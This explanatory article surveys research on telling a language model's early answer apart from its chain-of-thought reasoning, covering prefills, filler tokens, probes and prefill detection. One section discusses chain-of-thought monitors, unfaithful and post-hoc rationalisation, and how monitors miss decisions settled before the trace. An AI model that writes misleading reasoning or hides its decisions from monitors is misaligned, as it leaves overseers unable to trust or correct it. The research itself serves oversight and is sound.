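# How researchers separate a language model's early answer from its chain-of-thought reasoning

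## What an early answer is and why it is hard to separate from reasoning

A large language model usually answers hard questions better when it first writes out some reasoning, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace. But the model may favour one answer before it starts writing. This early answer is hard to study because the trace can read much the same whether it produced the answer or only led up to one the model already favoured.

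*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) includes a sample question that asks whether the sentence "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" is plausible. Option A is no and option B is yes. The answer is B, because Mbappé is a footballer and going in studs up is a dangerous kind of tackle. A model asked this question twice might answer B both times, first when told to reason step by step and then when told to give only the letter.

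The second run shows at most that the model can get to B without writing anything first. It does not show how the first run got there. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out that a model may work through alternatives in its trace and then come back to the answer it would have given anyway. Even so, researchers typically assume that if the answers match, the reasoning probably came after the conclusion, according to *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025).

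Answers can also match for two simpler reasons. On a question with two options, a random guess matches any other answer half the time. And a model that is good at the questions will give matching answers because it is right both times. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, a paper on this measure by Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, seems to share this concern, judging by its title. Mismatches are also hard to interpret. The two prompts differ in wording, and models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers even when the reasoning has no effect.

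### How written reasoning enters the computation

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a vector of numbers for each token and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which modifies the vector. These vectors are called activations, or hidden states in many papers. At every layer, the computation for a token can also use the activations of earlier tokens. The model uses the top layer's activations at the last token to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software running the model then picks one, adds it to the input, and repeats the process.

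A model also reads the reasoning it writes. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why this matters in the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models. Information in a Transformer moves from lower layers to higher ones, and a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only through a written token. Any calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers can perform must therefore pass through the text at some point, which is why Korbak and colleagues describe the chain of thought as a form of working memory.

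A short calculation does not need written steps. The model may well link Mbappé to football, and football to tackles, within its layers while it is still processing the prompt. The result then stays in the prompt's activations, where the model can use it to generate any later token, including the final answer. This leaves two paths from question to answer in the same run, one through the written text and one that bypasses it. Researchers cannot tell them apart by comparing the outputs of two runs.

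Developers train reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. Many of these models write their reasoning between an opening and a closing tag, then give the answer. Experimenters can write the beginning of the model's turn themselves, and the model has to continue from this inserted text, called a prefill. If the prefill contains the closing tag and a phrase that introduces an answer, the model has to answer without reasoning further. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, stop a trace in this way after each sentence and collect the forced answer, meaning the answer the model gives when it must respond at once. The first answer in the series comes from a run with no reasoning.

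### Three histories of the same answer

The B at the end of the Mbappé trace could have come about in three ways. The model may have settled on B while processing the question, before the trace began. Its activations may have favoured neither option until the trace connected the footballer with the tackle. Or they may have favoured A at first, and the reasoning then changed the answer to B. A reader who has only the finished trace cannot tell which happened.

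Experiments have found all of them. In the Qwen3 models that Datta and colleagues tested, the forced answer stayed the same from no reasoning through to the full trace on about half of the multiple-choice questions. When the task was to select a software tool, the answer hardly ever changed.

Reasoning makes a much larger difference in arithmetic. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) compares direct and reasoned answers on 25 tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, LLaMA 3.1 8B got 9% right when it answered directly and 85% when it reasoned. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 74% to 79% on questions about sports sentences like the one above, and lowered it from 63% to 53% on film recommendations. Any answer that LLaMA's activations favour before it starts on a GSM8K problem is therefore seldom correct.

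Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, built a synthetic task on which a direct answer can be no better than a guess. Llama 3.1 8B scored 17.8% without reasoning, about the same as guessing (17.9%), and 51.1% with a written rationale. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports a similar pattern. When the experimenters cut generation off after the first reasoning step, the model could give fewer than 5% of the answers that it eventually got right.

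Revision is harder to identify. Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared models' answers before and after reasoning, mostly on commonsense and analytical questions. Ordinary instruction-tuned models changed their answer in 25% of cases, and models trained to reason by reinforcement learning did so in 24%. Distilled models, which developers train on the written output of a stronger reasoning model, changed theirs in 65%. But a multiple-choice format makes a model pick a letter even when it has no preference, and the distilled models were much less certain at the start. So part of the 65% probably comes from models replacing a guess with a result, as in the GSM8K cases, rather than revising an answer. Forced answers can also change and then revert within a few sentences. Datta and colleagues counted about three of these brief flips per trace on multiple-choice and numeric questions, and they filter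 them out before counting a change as real.

How early a model's final answer can be recovered depends on the question as well as the model. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, on two question sets. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly calls for recall, they could recover the final answer with high accuracy from the start of the trace. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, this accuracy started much lower and rose as the reasoning went on.

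### Decodable, sufficient and operative

Suppose a researcher records the activations at the last token of the Mbappé prompt, before any reasoning. The researcher could make three different claims about the answer B and that recorded state.

An early answer is decodable if something outside the model can recover it from the model's activations. Researchers usually use a probe, a small classifier trained on activations from many other questions. The activations are sufficient if the model can produce the answer from them without written reasoning. They are operative if they help produce the answer when the model does reason, so that changing them can change the answer. Each claim needs its own experiment. The first requires training a probe, the second requires having the model skip the reasoning, and the third requires changing the activations while the model reasons.

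A model's activations can contain information that a classifier can use but the model's own output does not. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Inside-Out*. They asked three models factual questions, such as who wrote a given book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They also trained a classifier to judge from the activations whether a proposed answer was correct. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate, although the model never produced it in the 1,000 attempts. This is only loosely parallel to an early answer, because the classifier used activations for the question together with a candidate answer, and recognising a name is easier than coming up with it.

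*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for reasoning traces. Even when a probe successfully predicts an answer early in a trace, the model's output at that point may not favor that answer, and any preference for it may change as the computation continues.

Mehrafarin and Konstas used a more demanding test of sufficiency than skipping the reasoning. They copied the activation vector at each token of a written chain of thought, one at a time, into a second run of the same question in which the model had to answer directly. Each vector replaced the one in the same layer at the last position of the prompt. On average, the second run gave the correct answer for only 17% of the vectors from LLaMA 3.1 8B and 28% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B. A failure is weaker evidence than a success, since the model may need several vectors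 together and the test copies only one at a time.

A model's early answer can be enough to get a question right without determining the final answer. In the Anachronisms task, the model judges whether a statement about a historical event contains something from the wrong period. Cox and colleagues found that deleting the reasoning seldom changed a correct answer, but replacing it with reasoning that pointed to the opposite answer changed more than half of them, in every model they tested. In the runs where the wrong reasoning changed the answer, the early answer did not determine the final one.

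*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) reports that even when the text has not been altered, a trace that ends in a wrong answer can contain hidden states that yield the right one when transplanted into a direct-answer run. Random vectors of the same size reproduced 20.7% of the successful transplants, so a minority of the successes may have had little to do with what the states contained.

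Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) give an example of an operative state in *Therefore I am. I Think*. They trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether it would call a software tool, in some cases before it had written a single reasoning token. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction reversed the choice in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. Because that range is so wide, "operative" is best treated as a matter of degree. A leaning might also be operative without being sufficient, if it biases reasoning that the model still has to write out.

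Researchers do not share a vocabulary for early answers. Cox and colleagues write of a "pre-committed answer", Boppana and colleagues write of the model's belief, and Datta and colleagues infer a decision from forced answers. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* counts a run as committed only once the directly elicited answer is correct and stays correct at every later checkpoint. Han and colleagues object to treating a readable answer as a decision. From here on, "early answer" means the answer that a model's state favours before any reasoning, whether or not it lasts. The words decodable, sufficient and operative keep the meanings given above.

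### Post-hoc reasoning and the monitoring of models

Post-hoc reasoning is written reasoning that follows an answer already settled and does not determine it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, an influential 2023 paper, defines it in nearly the same way. Under this definition, post-hoc reasoning can be true or false. A model whose activations had already settled on B could still write that Mbappé plays football and that players go in studs up in football tackles. Both statements are correct, the conclusion follows from them, and a user could check the answer by reading them.

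In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked at pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models tended to answer yes, or tended to answer no, across a whole group of such questions and wrote arguments to support those answers. Uneven recall of the facts could produce the same pattern, though Arcuschin and colleagues think several lines of evidence favour rationalisation.

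Post-hoc reasoning also differs from unfaithful reasoning, which misrepresents how the model reached its answer. To separate the two, Lewis-Lim and colleagues planted a misleading cue in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option, and examined cases where it changed the answer. In some distilled models, the trace never acknowledged the cue but raised the probability of the cued answer step by step, so it was both unfaithful and influential. In reasoning models, that probability was often high from the start and stayed high, even when the trace acknowledged the cue. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports that unfaithful traces were more common when the model's initial preference was weak, while matching answers with and without reasoning occurred mostly when it was strong. If post-hoc and unfaithful reasoning were the same phenomenon,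 both should be most common on the same questions.

A trace that omits a real influence may be incomplete rather than misleading. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that any linear narrative has to compress a computation spread over many layers, and so will leave some of it out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, suggests in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* that the chain of thought is better seen as a scratchpad than as a story about the model's thinking.

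This matters because AI developers and safety researchers want to catch misbehaviour by reading what models write. A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system that reads the trace and flags anything suspicious. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why one might work. On hard tasks, a model has to put its reasoning into text to finish the task. On easier tasks, it may tend to do so anyway, though they consider this tendency much less dependable. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) is consistent with this account. It describes tests in which models could use planted clues to answer questions they could not feasibly answer otherwise. When a model needed its chain of thought to exploit a clue, the trace almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect it.

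A monitor can detect much less from a model's written reasoning when the model doesn't need that reasoning to reach its answer. On the easy questions in the study by Boppana and colleagues, probes and forced answers recovered the model's final answer well before a monitor reading the same trace could identify it. This delay does little harm when the answer is a multiple-choice letter. It could matter more when the model is choosing an action, as in the tool-calling experiments by Esakkiraja and colleagues. When steering reversed the model's choice in those experiments, the model often argued for the new choice in the reasoning that followed.

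## Tests that make a model answer without reasoning

Researchers can test whether a model needs its written reasoning by preventing it from writing any and seeing what it answers. There are several ways to do this, and each puts different text between the question and the answer, which can affect the result.

### Ways to skip the reasoning

The simplest way to get an answer without reasoning is to ask for one. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, told models, "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning." Researchers can give this instruction to any model, including commercial models whose developers do not let users write part of the model's turn, but the model may not follow it.

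Where prefills are possible, the experimenter can use a phrase that calls for an answer. For the Mbappé question, the model would read the question and its two options, then "Answer:" at the start of its own turn, so the obvious next token is A or B. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) used this prefill in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. Lei and colleagues also tried a more restrictive one, `The answer is \boxed{`, which opens a typesetting command that draws a box around the answer, so whatever the model writes next goes inside the box.

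Reasoning models need an extra step because their training leads them to open a reasoning block before they answer. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes supplying an empty block, made up of the opening tag, a blank line and the closing tag. *AdaptThink* (2025) gets the same effect with one token, by forcing the model's output to begin with the closing tag. Some software does the same when the user disables thinking. For example, a DeepSeek setup called DwarfStar starts the model's turn with the closing tag, according to Ronacher's *What Is Reasoning* (2026).

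Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, put the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." between the opening and closing tags of the model's thinking block. They called this method NoThinking and tested it mainly on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, using seven sets of problems in maths, coding and theorem proving. On the two theorem-proving sets, NoThinking did about as well as ordinary reasoning while using less than a third of the tokens. On the other five, it was less accurate when the model had one attempt at each problem and no limit on length. When both methods were limited to about 700 tokens, NoThinking scored 51.3% on a set of competition maths problems, compared with 28.9% for ordinary reasoning.

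The model still wrote out a worked solution after the closing tag, so none of these scores is for an immediate answer. On the coding problems, the whole response was not much shorter than before. NoThinking removes the long search, with its false starts and checks, but leaves a step-by-step derivation. To get an early answer, a researcher would have to add a phrase such as "Answer:" after the closing tag. Some models also go back to reasoning after the stock sentence. In *When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that QwQ-32B did this on about three quarters of a set of 500 harder maths problems.

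OpenAI's GPT-OSS models write their reasoning in a channel named "analysis" and their reply in one named "final". In the format that Ronacher reproduces, each channel's header consists of a special marker, the channel's name as an ordinary word, and another marker that opens the message. To skip the reasoning, an experimenter can prefill the header of the final channel and, optionally, an answer phrase after it. Ronacher describes the separation as a learned convention, so the model could still write its reasoning in the final channel.

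### Reasoning that moves into the answer

Lei and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave six models questions from six benchmarks, two each with yes/no, multiple-choice and open-ended maths answers. They switched thinking off using each model's own setting, except in Gemini 3 Flash, where they could only set it to minimal. Then they examined any text that came before the answer.

Three measures describe the text a model writes before its answer. The empty-thinking rate is the share of responses that contain nothing except a readable answer in the requested format. The relevance score measures how close the text before the answer is in meaning to the question, and is zero if there is no text. The explicit inference rate is the share of responses whose text includes at least one step of reasoning, such as a calculation or the elimination of an option. GPT-5.5 judged whether a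 response included such a step, without seeing which model had written the text or whether the answer was right. Five human annotators labelled a sample of 600 responses and agreed with GPT-5.5 98.8% of the time on average.

The explicit inference rate depended heavily on the type of question:

| Question type | Thinking switched off | Thinking off and told to give only the answer |
|---|---|---|
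| Yes/no | 5.15% | 0.12% |
| Multiple choice | 45.57% | 5.39% |
| Open-ended | 99.69% | 62.00% |

With thinking off, the average relevance score also rose, from 0.05 on yes/no questions to 0.41 on multiple-choice questions and 0.85 on open-ended ones. Two of the Qwen3 models produced about three quarters of the responses behind these averages, so the exact figures mostly describe those two. But the order of the three question types was the same in every model with thinking off.

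The "only the answer" column doesn't show which models obeyed the strict instruction. On the GSM8K word problems, Qwen3-32B almost always obeyed, and its accuracy fell by 49 percentage points compared with the ordinary thinking-off setting. GPT-5.4 always obeyed and lost 23 points, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash obeyed on 87% of problems and lost 25. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B practically never obeyed. They kept writing out their working, and their accuracy hardly changed.

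Maths problems are harder than most yes/no questions, which could explain some of the difference between question types. To check, Lei and colleagues took multiple-choice questions with numerical answers and rewrote each one as a yes/no question, which asked whether a proposed answer was correct, and as an open-ended question with no options. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B wrote visible inference on 87% of the original questions, 37% of the yes/no versions and 90% of the open-ended ones. Its accuracy was 78%, 79% and 53%, respectively. Guessing would get about half of the yes/no versions right, so that score is less impressive than it looks, but the form of the question clearly matters even when the problem stays the same.

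A score from a model with thinking switched off is therefore a poor measure of early answers on open-ended questions, because nearly every response includes some reasoning. Discarding those responses would not fix this, because the rest would mostly be answers to questions the model finds easy to answer outright. A prefill avoids this selection bias, but even a prefill that opened the answer box did not always prevent reasoning. On one word problem, Qwen3-235B wrote the whole calculation inside the box: "170 + 23 - 20 - 13 = 160".

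### Filler tokens and repeated questions

A response that contains only the answer can still depend on a good deal of computation. Some of the evidence comes from tests with filler tokens, such as dots or a count from 1 to 100, which carry no information about the question. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) found that models gained nothing when dots replaced their chain of thought. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that small models could learn to use filler, but only with training designed for it. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) reported that repeating the question neither improved nor worsened performance on three question-answering datasets.

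Newer models behave differently. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that recent models solved more maths problems without a chain of thought when the prompt included filler tokens or repeated the problem. The models had no special training for this. He found a similar effect on questions that require several facts in sequence. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that using a count up to 300 as filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-step questions from 18% to 34%.

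Baherwani and colleagues followed Greenblatt's design for one of their tasks, in which each problem nests five to seven arithmetic operations. Another task was to multiply two four-digit numbers. Before each problem, the model saw ten solved examples, each with a question and a correct answer but no reasoning. In the filler condition, the numbers from 1 to 100 stood between question and answer, both in the examples and in the problem itself. The model then had to answer at once. These are the accuracies for five of the thirteen models:

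| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | 40.2% | 61.0% | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest gain, from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic. But its developer does not allow prefills, so Baherwani and colleagues warn that selection effects may have influenced this result. The type of filler also matters, since counting had no effect on Qwen3-235B's multiplication but some other sequences improved it.

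Repeating the whole prompt also helps recent models. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tested this on Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models that had been asked not to reason. Repetition improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and lowered it in none. According to the paper, this is because a model processes each token using only the tokens before it, so the activations for the start of a question cannot reflect how the question ends. In the second copy, every token can draw on the complete question.

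### Why tokens without content can help

Repeating the question helps the model interpret it better, while adding dots after it only gives the model more places to compute. A hundred dots add a hundred passes through the layers before the model must answer, and each pass can use the activations of the question and of earlier dots.

These passes cannot replace the working memory that written reasoning provides. Filler is the same whatever the model has computed, so it cannot carry a result back to the lower layers. It allows more calculations in parallel, but not more steps in sequence.

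Brauer and colleagues found signs of such calculations in two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. In one task, the models had to add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The researchers read the activations at each filler position through the model's own output layer. The first number tended to appear at early filler positions and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer, but only when the model went on to answer correctly. Filler placed before the question gave no benefit, which fits this account because the model has not yet seen the question.

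The researchers also copied the stored activations at the filler positions from one question's run into another's. Both questions in each pair had the form "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", with the same number to add but a different fact. With 100 dots, the copied activations made the model give the other question's answer in 13% of cases. The model therefore used something stored at the filler positions, although in most runs copying it was not enough to replace the answer.

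Extra calculation cannot fully explain why filler helps. Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions in Qwen3-235B from using anything that came before them, including the question. Filler still improved the model's multiplication when the prompt had no solved examples. They suggest that filler may sometimes help by changing how the model distributes its attention. But filler made of lists of animals or fruits reduced Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy from about 90% to nearly zero, and the model often abandoned the short answer format.

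Calling an immediate answer "unreasoned" is therefore misleading. The model may have retrieved facts, combined them and even checked the result without writing any of this down. In another experiment, Baherwani and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 to write "N/A" instead of the product whenever the product was odd. It did so on 33.5% of the odd cases without filler and 44.5% with it, so on some problems it identified the product as odd without writing the product down.

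The methods for skipping reasoning also add tokens. A stock sentence about having finished thinking is the same for every question and comes between the question and the answer, as filler does. Brauer and colleagues gave Kimi K2.5 an empty reasoning block, and adding filler still raised its accuracy on systems of equations from 31% to 46%. Two studies that both report "accuracy without reasoning" may therefore have let the model do different amounts of computation before answering, so researchers need to know exactly what text each study used to compare them.

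### Why shared errors are more informative

Researchers usually compare the model's immediate answer with the one it gives after reasoning. Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions and, after reasoning, gets 80 right and 20 wrong. Without reasoning, it gives the same correct letter on 72 of the 80 and the same wrong letter on 12 of the 20. The two sets of answers match on 84 questions, which might suggest that the model's answers mostly didn't depend on its reasoning.

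But the 72 matching correct answers are only weak evidence that the reasoning repeats the early answer. The model can answer 90% of those 80 questions correctly without reasoning, so 90% would match even if the reasoning worked out every answer afresh, compared with 100% if it only repeated the early answer. A correct match is therefore only about 1.1 times as likely under repetition as under fresh reasoning (1 divided by 0.9).

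The errors are a better test. If the immediate answers to those 20 questions were unrelated to the reasoned ones and equally likely to be any of the four letters, about 5 would match by chance, and the probability of 12 or more matches would be roughly one in a thousand. Each matching error is 4 times as likely if the reasoned answer repeats the immediate one (probability 1) as it is by chance (probability 0.25). Examiners who suspect copying look at shared mistakes for the same reason, since two students who know the subject can give the same right answer without copying.

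The one-in-four baseline is probably too low, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If the reasoning led to the most tempting wrong option on all 20 questions, and the model chose that option 60% of the time when it answered immediately, we would expect 12 matches even if the early answer had no influence. Researchers can look for these tempting options by giving the questions to other models and seeing whether they choose the same wrong answers. They can also shuffle the options separately for each run and compare the content of the answers, so that a general preference for the letter A doesn't count as agreement.

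Even an excess of shared errors that remains after these checks may have a common cause. A model that mistakes "studs up" for a horse-riding phrase might answer A to the Mbappé question immediately. When told to reason, it might write out the same mistake and conclude A from it. The errors would match because both runs relied on that mistake, but the written step could still have been necessary for the second answer.

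### What matching and differing answers show

When a model's immediate answer matches its reasoned one, the match is evidence that the model can reach that answer without writing out its reasoning. As with the two Mbappé runs, it does not show that the early state contributed to the answer when the model did reason. Nor does it establish which answer the model favoured just before it would have started reasoning, because the immediate answer comes from a slightly later state. By then the model has read "Answer:" or a closing tag, and it may have done part of the work while processing those extra tokens.

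In one of Lei and colleagues' tests, a prefill brought out a model's early answer, but that answer did not determine its final one. The question was about a crab and a king-size mattress, and the prefill made Qwen3-235B put an answer in the box immediately. The model wrote "yes", then compared the crab's leg span with the mattress and corrected its answer to "no".

A wrong or different immediate answer may mean that the early state was insufficient, but the prefill may also have caused it. On the yes/no questions in Lei and colleagues' study, the instruction to give only the answer removed almost all visible reasoning, and average accuracy stayed at about 84%. With the open-box prefill instead, accuracy averaged 75% across the four models that accepted prefills. Lost reasoning cannot explain that drop, because the models wrote almost no reasoning under the answer-only instruction either.

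Some of the difference may come from the prefill test's smaller samples and different version of DeepSeek, but much of it seems to come from formatting. Across all three types of question, DeepSeek left the first box empty, unclosed or otherwise unusable in about a third of its responses, and each of these counted as wrong. In one case it left the box empty and then wrote "no, because Hawaii is a U.S. state, not a territory", so the scoring missed an answer that the model could produce at once.

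## Inserted text that the model could have written itself

A box that the model leaves empty is easy to spot, but a prefill can have other effects that do not show in the output. Besides skipping the model's reasoning, it changes the model's state, because every later token can depend on the activations of the inserted text.

Suppose an experimenter inserts "Verdict rendered: option" after the Mbappé question and records the activations at the last token. These may reflect a leaning towards B, but they may also reflect how unlikely the model was to write those words, a switch from its reasoning style to its answering style, or the start of a return to what it would normally write.

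A Transformer keeps no separate record of whether it generated a token or someone inserted it. If the inserted words are exactly the ones the model would have generated, its activations are the same as in an untouched run. Problems come from text that the model would not have written at that point, so researchers use an on-distribution prefill, which is text that the model could plausibly have produced in that context.

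### End-of-thinking tokens that fail to end the thinking

The closing tag of a reasoning block seems a safe thing to insert, since a reasoning model normally writes one itself. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, found that it often fails to stop the reasoning. They used two methods that cut a trace short to save computation. DEER inserts the tag once the model is confident enough in a trial answer, and DynaSoR does so once several trial answers agree. In some runs the model carried on after the inserted tag, wrote another closing tag of its own, and only then gave its answer. The table shows how often this happened, averaged over four sets of maths problems and GPQA-Diamond:

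| Model | DEER | DynaSoR |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 16.3% | 28.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% |

Koh and colleagues looked more closely at R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on 500 maths problems. The model never wrote an extra tag when it closed the block itself. When DEER closed it, extra tags were rare if less than a fifth of the reasoning was missing, but appeared in about 40% of runs if more than nine tenths was missing.

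The text before the extra tag looked like more reasoning. It contained nearly every "Wait", a word these models often use when they go back over a step. It also tended to be longer when DEER had removed more of the trace (a correlation of 0.67).

One possible explanation is that the model gives the inserted tag too little attention. When a Transformer computes the activations for a token, it scores each earlier token and converts the scores into weights that set how much each token contributes. Koh and colleagues added a constant to the inserted tag's score throughout the answer. Weights are proportional to the exponential of the scores, so adding 4 makes the tag's weight about 55 times larger relative to every other token's. In R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with DEER, this cut the rate of extra tags from 16.3% to 3.8% and nearly halved the length of the answers. Boosting the token just before the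 tag made the problem worse, so the effect depends on which token is boosted.

Attention seems to be only part of the cause. The same kind of boost, at a lower setting, reduced QwQ-32B's rate only from 33.9% to 28.0%. When the reasoning was skipped altogether, QwQ-32B wrote an extra tag in 60% of runs, while the other three models almost never did. Koh and colleagues suspect that QwQ-32B learned this pattern in training.

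The extra reasoning also appears to have helped. On the 99 maths problems where R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had originally written an extra tag, the boost lowered accuracy from 92% to 80%. A researcher who treated those original answers as forced answers would have overestimated how well the model could answer at the cut without further reasoning.

Counting extra tags is not enough to catch this. All four models wrote much longer answers when the reasoning was skipped than after a full trace, including the three that rarely produced an extra tag. Forbidding R1-Distill-Qwen-14B to write a second tag made its answers longer and less accurate.

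Putting a phrase that announces the answer before the inserted tag worked better. It reduced extra tags to 0.1% of runs, with accuracy slightly above the original level. In untouched runs, the models often write a boxed answer just before they close the block, so a tag inserted in the middle of a calculation lacks its usual context, even though the tag itself is common in the models' output.

### Reasoning and answering modes

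The activations also change at the closing tag. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, subtracting the average activation of reasoning tokens from that of answering tokens gives a direction that clearly separates the two groups from about the fifth layer onwards. The average activation along this direction changes sign abruptly at the closing tag. The separation remains after adjusting for each token's average activation, so different word choices in reasoning and answers do not explain it.

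This matters when comparing a model's state before and after a prefill. If the prefill closes the reasoning block after the Mbappé question, the activations may change a lot simply because the model has begun to answer, whichever option it favours. It is fairer to use the same prefill on many questions and compare the activations where the model answers A with those where it answers B.

The direction for maths questions differs from the one for philosophy or history. Adding it to the activations at one layer makes text from the other mode more likely, but the effect is partial and varies between prompts. The mode is therefore not a simple switch, at least in this model, and an inserted tag could leave a model somewhere between reasoning and answering. Koh and colleagues' results are consistent with that, although they inferred the failed transitions from the models' behaviour and changes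 to attention, and could not observe the internal state directly.

### Whether models recognise text they did not write

A model might also treat a prefill as text it didn't write. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) use "prefill awareness" to mean a model's ability to tell inserted text from its own output. They tested this ability on harmless preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games, and kept only the questions on which a model made the same choice across seven rewordings. Then they inserted text arguing for one of the options, either as part of the model's reasoning, as the opening of its answer, or as a complete earlier reply.

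They measured detection and resistance. Detection means that the model, when asked afterwards, correctly says that some of its earlier text was not its own. Resistance means that its final choice differs from the one the inserted text supports.

Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of prefills that opposed its usual preference, depending on where they were placed. It never flagged untouched text as inserted. It resisted 49% of the prefills placed in its reasoning, but in about half of those cases it still attributed the text to itself afterwards. When the prefill was at the start of the answer, the model went along with it but later identified it as foreign in 28% of cases. Across all eight models, detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated (0.08).

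Detection and resistance also depend on different features of the text. When another model rephrased the inserted reasoning, detection rose sharply in Anthropic's models, but resistance changed little. Resistance depended much more on whether the text opposed the model's usual choice. When it did, the odds of resistance were 6.5 to 32 times higher, depending on the model.

A model may therefore return to its usual answer because its preference survived the prefill, without recognising that anyone had interfered. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural tests cannot easily distinguish a surviving preference from a reaction to the inserted text. This matters for research on early answers because a surviving preference is evidence about the early answer, while the reaction is a side effect of the experiment.

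Some clues models use to recognize inserted text are unrelated to its meaning. In one set of transcripts, the evaluation software had added hidden tags to messages from GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags when explaining why it classified the messages as not its own, and removing the tags changed the results substantially.

In a separate test, Wang and colleagues asked fourteen models to continue conversations in which one reply had been replaced. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever remarked on the replacement unprompted, although several models could identify replaced replies well above chance when asked. If a model continues without commenting on a prefill, that is therefore weak evidence that it treated the prefill as its own text.

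### How to build an on-distribution prefill

These findings suggest a procedure for making a prefill and checking it:

1. Run the model normally on the same questions many times, and collect its short answers or the openings of its responses. Use one of these as the prefill, or a phrase that many of them share.
2. Copy the format that the model learned in training, including its tags, spaces and line breaks. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for example, sometimes writes an empty reasoning block of its own accord, so an experimenter can insert exactly that block.
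3. Compute the prefill's log-probability and compare it with that of the model's ordinary output at the same point.
4. Run the same model on the same questions with a neutral prefill, which has a similar length and format but favours no answer. If the neutral text produces the same change, the content of the original prefill probably did not cause it.
5. Read some of the continuations, looking for extra closing tags, renewed reasoning and unusable answers.

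*Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) shows why familiar wording is not enough by itself. The researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to memorise facts about 60 invented authors, using training data in which the reasoning restated an author's biography before the answer. They then trained the model to stop giving the memorised answers, but did not apply this second round of training to the reasoning. Finally, they gave it the first six words of a distinctive phrase about each author and checked whether its answer contained the full phrase.

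When the model wrote its own reasoning, the full phrase appeared for 60% of the authors. Li and colleagues then replaced the reasoning with short prefills that reused first sentences from their training data, to avoid introducing unfamiliar text. The rate fell to 37% with "Completing a fact I know about" and the author's name. It was also 37% with a plainer version without "I know", from a different training format, and 20% with an empty reasoning block.

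Without the plainer version, a reader might have attributed the drop to the wording of the first prefill. The equal rates suggest that the two texts had the same effect because both replaced the full reasoning. A single training run would have supported a confident conclusion about the direction of this effect, but the direction reversed when Li and colleagues repeated the training with a different random seed. In that run, the rate rose from 68% with the model's own reasoning to between 98% and 100% with the three prefills.

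To be in-distribution, the whole inserted passage, including where it ends, has to be something the model might write. Li and colleagues describe their prefills as in-distribution because of where the sentences came from, which is reasonable for the opening words. But in training the model went on to restate the biography, whereas in the prefills the block closed after a single phrase.

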